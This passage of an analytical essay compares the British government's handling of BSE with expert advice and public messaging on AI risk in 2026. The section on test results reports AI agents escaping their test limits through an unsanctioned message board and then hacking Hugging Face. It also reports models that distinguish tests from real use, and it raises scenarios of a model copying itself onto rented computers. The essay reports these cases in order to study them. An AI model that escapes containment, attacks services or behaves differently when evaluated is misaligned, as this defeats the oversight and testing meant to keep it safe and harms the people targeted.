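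The third survey was meant to check this result on people who should not have been exposed. Gill, Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices*, looked at appendixes removed before 1980 or taken from people born in 1996 or later, and expected to find no positives. *Variant CJD*, a later review, reports seven positives among 29,516 samples, two from the older group and five from the younger. It describes this rate, about one in 4,200, as statistically similar to that of the second survey. Either some abnormal PrP is unrelated to BSE, in which case the surveys may greatly overstate silent infection, or people ate infected material for longer than assumed, including after the controls were supposed to be working.

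Defenders of the reassurance can still argue that the risk was small. Roughly one person in 300,000 has died, although the population ate most of the infected cattle. The controls cannot fully explain the low death toll, because much of the exposure came before the SBO ban. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, a review of research on the human disease, suggests that a substantial natural barrier may limit infection between cattle and people. Southwood's group had guessed that such a barrier existed, and calling the risk to an individual "remote" was not far wrong.

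But nobody knew in 1989 or 1996 how strong the species barrier was, and officials should be judged on the range of outcomes they could not exclude. Ministers had also gone well beyond "remote" to claims such as "perfectly safe" and "no conceivable risk", which the low toll does not make true. Aldy and Viscusi call the early forecasts "wildly inaccurate" but still regard the British response as a major policy disaster, partly because officials dismissed the risk and lost the public's trust.

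Hindsight can also be unfair to officials who take precautions. Southwood asked how people would have judged MAFF if it had wrecked the beef industry in the 1980s and BSE had then proved harmless. This is a good argument against slaughtering the national herd on a suspicion, but a much weaker one against a £1.5 million scheme to keep visibly sick cows out of food, because the loss would have been small if BSE had been harmless.

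### Does candour build trust?

The inquiry and Jasanoff both expected openness about uncertainty to build trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested parts of this claim in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. People read a fact on a topic such as immigration or global warming, with or without being told how uncertain it was. Those told of the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Most of the decrease came when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

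That is more encouraging for a statistical office than for a minister in 1989. Scientists then had no credible range for the risk from beef, so ministers would have had to express the uncertainty in words, the form that reduced trust more. They would also have had to admit doubt about whether a danger existed at all, which is more alarming than doubt about the size of a migration figure.

Vaccines are a closer parallel, because officials want people to accept a product as well as believe a claim. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Michael Bang Petersen, Alexander Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes that compared vague messages with frank ones disclosing either good or bad features of a vaccine. Frankness about bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated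 but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. If the same holds for food, candour about BSE would have immediately reduced beef sales, as officials feared, but protected their credibility.

Two other studies examined what happens when a confident official turns out to be wrong. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, tested messages about COVID-19 projections on more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising uncertainty lowered trust in some settings, and playing it down could raise support in the short term, but that gain shrank or became a loss when projections were later reversed. Eleonore Batteux, Avri Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during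 a pandemic*, gave 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, followed by conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to be vaccinated both fell further among those who had heard the confident version, by about a third of a standard deviation.

These results support the inquiry's advice for cases where bad news eventually arrives. They also show why officials are tempted to ignore it, since the drawbacks of candour are immediate and the benefit may never come if the danger turns out not to be real. The experiments measured reactions within a single survey. The public heard assurances about beef for seven years and then learned that people were dying. No experiment can reproduce that, and the real loss of trust may have been much larger.

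### What reform changed

The largest reform came before the inquiry had finished. In April 2000 the government set up the Food Standards Agency (FSA) to protect consumers, with no duty to promote farming. It abolished MAFF the following year. The law requires the FSA to make its decisions and the information behind them accessible to the public. The FSA's *Our history* records that the agency's board has met in public from the beginning.

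Advisory committees changed too. The government issued codes of practice for them, which participants in the 2001 discussion saw as a welcome result of BSE. SEAC had already begun to work much as the inquiry later recommended. When it advised on beef on the bone in 1997, it set out the likely consequences of several options and identified the decisions that ministers would have to make themselves.

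The first test of these reforms was the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, and Ferguson-Smith, who had sat on the inquiry, thought the government had failed it. Just Food reported his complaint that the task force handling the epidemic had overlooked the BSE report, and that better procedures for appointing scientific advisers had not come in quickly enough. He was "rather devastated" that ministers had chosen to hold three inquiries into the epidemic in private. Millstone (2006) similarly argued in *The lessons of BSE for science-based risk governance* that policy-makers had learned mainly the easy lessons. Meeting in public, for example, is much easier than admitting that cost has influenced a safety decision.

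The FSA's own language shows that the old habits persist. Jebb (2025), in *FSA Chair's lecture to the Institute of Food Science and Technology*, described being "guided by the science" as part of the agency's DNA, and said that when gene-edited foods reach the shops "the public don't need to worry", because the agency and its committees will have assessed the risks for them. Unlike MAFF, the FSA publishes its assessments, so outsiders can check whether the assurance is justified. But publishing them does not guarantee that people will believe the agency. Jebb also said that false claims about Bovaer, a feed additive that reduces methane from cows, spread quickly online even though the FSA and regulators in many other countries had found milk and meat from treated cows to be safe.

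The latest change brings some of the FSA's advisers closer to government. In *Food Standards Agency*, a ministerial statement of 14 January, Dalton (2026) announced that four scientific committees would change from advisory non-departmental public bodies, which stand at arm's length from government, to departmental expert committees. They advise on toxic chemicals, food poisoning, novel foods and animal feed. Their remits, secretariats and members stay the same, and the FSA, which they chiefly advise, does not have MAFF's duty to promote an industry. The new status could still matter if a future government wanted more say over who sits on the committees or what they publish. A MAFF official told the inquiry that the key to using outside experts was "setting up the Committee, who is on it, and the nature of their investigations".

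## How far do the lessons carry over to expert advice on AI risk?

Few people have compared BSE with AI in print. The most direct comparison is in Carnegie UK's (2023) response to the government's white paper on AI regulation. Carnegie is a charitable foundation that helped to shape Britain's online safety law. Ministers had proposed to leave AI to existing regulators and adjust the rules as evidence of harm came in. Carnegie replied that the harms would be "entrenched long before the regulators have time to gather and review the evidence". Farmers had likewise been giving calves infected feed for years before vets recognised BSE.

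Carnegie wanted the government to adopt a version of the precautionary principle that a group of its own risk specialists, the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment, published in 2002. The group set two conditions, which officials should judge on the best scientific advice they can get in the time available. There must be good reason to believe that something may harm the environment or the health of people, animals or plants. Scientists must also be so unsure of the likelihood or the consequences that they cannot assess the risk confidently enough to guide a decision. When both conditions hold, the government should act without waiting for proof, although the group preferred letting an activity continue "at risk" to banning it.

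BSE met both conditions by May 1990 at the latest, when the death of Max the cat weakened the comparison with scrapie. AI easily meets the second, but the first is harder to apply because many of the harms feared from AI, such as attacks on computer networks, would affect health only indirectly. A government can also use the principle to decide when to act, but not how much to spend or who should pay, and ministers had too often left those questions to SEAC.

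Carnegie's account of BSE is less convincing. It grouped BSE with genetically modified foods and nanotechnology as "scares" that resembled "the current AI moral panic", and blamed scientists for communicating badly and the media for amplifying the risks. The Phillips Inquiry instead blamed official reassurance. In a passage quoted by emfs.info, a website about electric and magnetic fields, it found that ministers, officials and scientific committees "were all apprehensive that the public would react irrationally". A government that accepted Carnegie's account might conclude that its main task was to prevent panic, as MAFF did. But Carnegie's recommendation does not depend on that account, and fits the inquiry's better.

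Other writers on AI risk mention BSE in passing or choose different precedents. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, suggests only that BSE outbreaks might explain why European meat inspection adopted risk-based rules. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled their engineers. The parallels drawn here between BSE and the events of 2026 are therefore inferences that the people involved have not made.

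### What a clean test result shows

In 1990 the absence of human cases was little evidence that BSE could not infect people, because cases would not yet have appeared even if it could, and doctors could not settle the question by experimenting on people. People who test AI models are better placed, since they don't have to wait for victims. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models and advises ministers on their risks, can spend weeks trying to make a model do something dangerous. If skilled testers try hard and fail, that is some evidence that the model can't easily be made to do it.

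But test results for AI go out of date much faster. The BSE agent behaved as a single strain throughout the epidemic, so a finding from 1990 about which tissues were infectious still held in 1996. AI developers replace their models within months, and the new model may have abilities the old one lacked. So even a well-run test that finds no problems in one model is weak evidence about its successor.

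In November 2026, AISI's directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. British ministers had used nearly the same phrase about beef, but to mean that nobody had shown it to be dangerous. If they had asked in 1990 for evidence that abattoirs were removing every spinal cord, they would have found the real weakness in the safeguards much earlier.

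A test can miss a danger that is already there. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may fail to notice dangerous abilities before release. BSE offers no parallel, since an infected cow looked healthy but did not behave differently for the inspector. Testing can also be dangerous. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the committee chair Chi Onwurah to the AI minister, describes how several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

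Bengio and his colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI advances quickly, but evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The BSE record suggests that this dilemma is much harder for some measures than for others. Weak evidence could justify buying visibly sick cattle in 1988, but not slaughtering the national herd, which would have cost thousands of times as much. By the same reasoning, a government needs much less evidence to make AI companies report serious incidents than to make them stop developing new models.

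Some measures also produce the missing evidence, as random tests of apparently healthy cattle would have done for BSE. The Foundation for Science and Technology's record of Lord Phillips's 2001 lecture on his findings lists the surveillance of animal disease as the first of his lessons. The nearest equivalent for AI is incident reporting. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory reporting among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

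### What ministers have told the public

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, gave an assurance that sounded much like those about beef. Asked in an interview for the BBC whether she had any worries about AI, she replied, "No, I think that how it is developing is safe," and added that the government had to think through the implications for jobs (Chorley, *AI minister Kendall says she doesn't use AI at work*).

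Kendall gave her answer while riding in a driverless car, in a demonstration by the British firm Wayve, so she may have had driverless cars in mind. She was also promoting a £500 million public fund for British AI companies, and she said that she was a historian and not a computer scientist. In June she took a more balanced line, speaking of "seizing the opportunities, dealing with the risks" (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). A single unscripted answer is also very different from seven years of assurances about beef.

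Even so, the answer had the same defect, because Kendall did not specify which systems were safe, against which dangers, or on what conditions. AISI was part of her department at the time, and in December 2025 it had reported that its testers could get round the safeguards of every system they had examined. Someone who heard only the minister's answer would not have known this, just as shoppers in 1995 did not know that vets were finding spinal cord on carcasses.

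By the autumn the government had changed its tone. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, read parts of AISI's letter aloud to a committee of MPs. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read the directors' statement that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. His office published the letter the same afternoon. In 1990, by contrast, a MAFF official assured ministers that the most inflammatory passages were gone from SEAC's draft on the safety of beef.

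Yet expert advice can lose its qualifications when it is turned into a warning, as well as when it is turned into a reassurance. In their letter, AISI's directors wrote that it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could build more capable AI without people (recursive self-improvement). Burnham read out that passage, then commented that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed Burnham's words to the letter. The official account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), quoted Burnham as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

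Burnham may turn out to be right, but a tentative judgement became firmer at each step within a day, much as Southwood's "remote" did. Readers can at least compare the headlines with the letter, which they could not do with SEAC's draft. The experiments on reversed COVID-19 projections suggest that the more confident versions will damage trust more if the danger does not appear.

### Whom the advisers depend on

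Until July 2026 AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promoted the AI industry. This arrangement resembled MAFF's, but AISI existed to investigate risks and published research under its own name, whereas MAFF's vets worked inside a ministry that controlled what they could tell outsiders.

Burnham abolished the department soon after taking office. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and support for innovative firms went to a new business department. AISI is therefore no longer in the industry's main sponsor department. But the Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the public sector. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth.

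The separation is also weaker than the formal structure suggests. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* criticises this split because it leaves Narayan without the backing of a united department. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her double role could bring warnings into strategy early, whereas MAFF was slow to tell the chief medical officer about BSE. It could also make AISI's advice harder to distinguish from government policy.

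The government still seems to give growth a lot of weight. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the government had focused on the benefits of AI for growth, though the report acknowledged important steps on some risks, especially to national security. But health officials had reassured the public about beef as eagerly as MAFF, so another departmental move might achieve little. It probably matters more who can alter or delay what the experts publish. The Food Standards Agency has a legal duty of openness, which is firmer protection than a minister's goodwill. AISI's letter became public because Burnham asked for it to be, and a prime minister who disliked its message might not have asked.

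AISI also depends on the companies whose models it tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that companies co-operate with it voluntarily. They do not have to show it a new model before release, tell it about an incident, or act when it disagrees with their own safety assessment. AISI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whether or not it softens its findings. The committee also wanted ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, much as the inquiry had wanted ministers to stop delegating policy to SEAC.

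Government advisers may also have interests in AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah told the AI minister that this was "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it.

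Experts inside the companies are more exposed. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI announced the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October 2026. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

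Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee might mishandle them while raising a sound concern. The possible effect on colleagues resembles the BSE case. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Officials' treatment of Richard Lacey probably discouraged other scientists from disagreeing openly too, even though his worst forecast was wrong.

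Today's dissenters can at least get a hearing quickly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session four days after OpenAI's announcement. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the MPs immediately put their evidence to representatives of both companies.

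### Planning for bad news

The usual way of ranking national risks might not have prepared ministers for the news of March 1996. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated chance below one in 100,000 a year. In 1990 most experts would have expected any human cases of BSE to take more than two years to appear, so a similar assessment might well have excluded the danger.

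Mengesha and his colleagues propose that governments stop trying to predict which AI crisis is most likely and ask what they would need to be able to do in many different ones. For example, officials can work out who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown, without agreeing on how likely the event is. Officials doing the same exercise for BSE in 1990 would have asked what the government would do if the Edinburgh unit reported ten unusual patients. They might then have checked whether abattoirs could bone older cattle on a national scale before ministers announced that it would be required.

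The researchers tried the method on four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. In each class, they chose scenarios that were as varied as possible, regardless of likelihood. They then judged whether each government capability would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

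A research team judged, in a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, that in most cases the government could not use a capability in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could cope with some of the biological and cyber scenarios but had less to offer if people lost control of an AI system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. The pilot is too small to guide spending, and the team supplied the ratings itself, with no more than two for each capability. It does show that planners can start without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

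Packer's fear that a leaked contingency plan would wreck a market is a weaker objection for AI, since the prime minister has already warned of the danger in public. The government has also begun to prepare. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported in October that the government intended to change legislation and set up new incident response for AI threats. In November, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But the MPs' list of gaps includes the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. A plan that relies on such a power would fail when officials needed it. The Phillips Inquiry asked for clear legal powers for the same reason.

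### Where AI differs from BSE

The inquiry's advice to publish expert findings needs more qualification for AI, because some findings could help attackers. Nobody could have used the fact that spinal cord was infectious to attack anyone. The December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that the two companies had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

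That is a defensible compromise, since people can learn that a weakness exists without learning how to exploit it. But a company or ministry could also cite security to hide something embarrassing, and a reader who sees only that something was withheld cannot tell whether the reason is genuine. The BSE case suggests that someone independent should see the full findings and check.

Companies also hold far more of the evidence about AI than they did about BSE. Most of the important facts about BSE came from government vets and laboratories, or from abattoirs that government inspectors could enter. AI developers build the models, run many of the tests, and largely decide who sees the results. A committee that publishes everything it knows, as the inquiry wanted, may still know too little. In the exchange with Burnham, Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said that Anthropic had redacted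 much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham proposed letting independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps by working inside their laboratories.

Slow procedures are poorly suited to AI because it changes quickly. The Phillips Inquiry took almost three years, during which AI developers would replace their models several times. Rules that name a particular technique may soon be obsolete, whereas the ban on specified bovine offal stayed useful for years because the anatomy of cattle did not change. AI controls may also have to come earlier. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them, much as infected meat could not be recalled after people had eaten it.

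Perhaps the largest difference is that some AI developers warn of extreme dangers from their own technology, whereas the beef industry did not warn people that beef might kill them. Critics suspect the developers' motives. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

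Price answers that ignoring a true warning of human extinction would be far worse than heeding a false one, because society would lose everything rather than waste some effort. He therefore thinks that even a very small chance of extinction deserves serious attention. As a rough upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the risk of commercial flights, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million. He also points out that leading academics are among those who are worried.

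His argument is a good reason to investigate a warning whatever the motives of the person giving it. It helps much less in choosing what to do next, because almost any imaginable catastrophe would meet such a low standard, and precautions can be very costly. Southwood's question about what people would have thought if MAFF had ruined the beef industry for nothing applies here too. AI companies are also not the only ones with something to gain from alarm. AISI has no product to sell, but it could benefit because governments spend more on safety research when they are worried. The 2026 Budget put another £500 million towards testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services.

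Most of the financial and political pressure during the BSE crisis favoured calm, so a sceptical listener could simply have discounted official reassurance. The pressures around AI are more mixed. A minister launching an investment fund has reasons to sound calm, while a developer may gain from alarm when it seeks investors and from calm when it opposes a new rule. Listeners therefore have to ask each of them what evidence and conditions their claims depend on.
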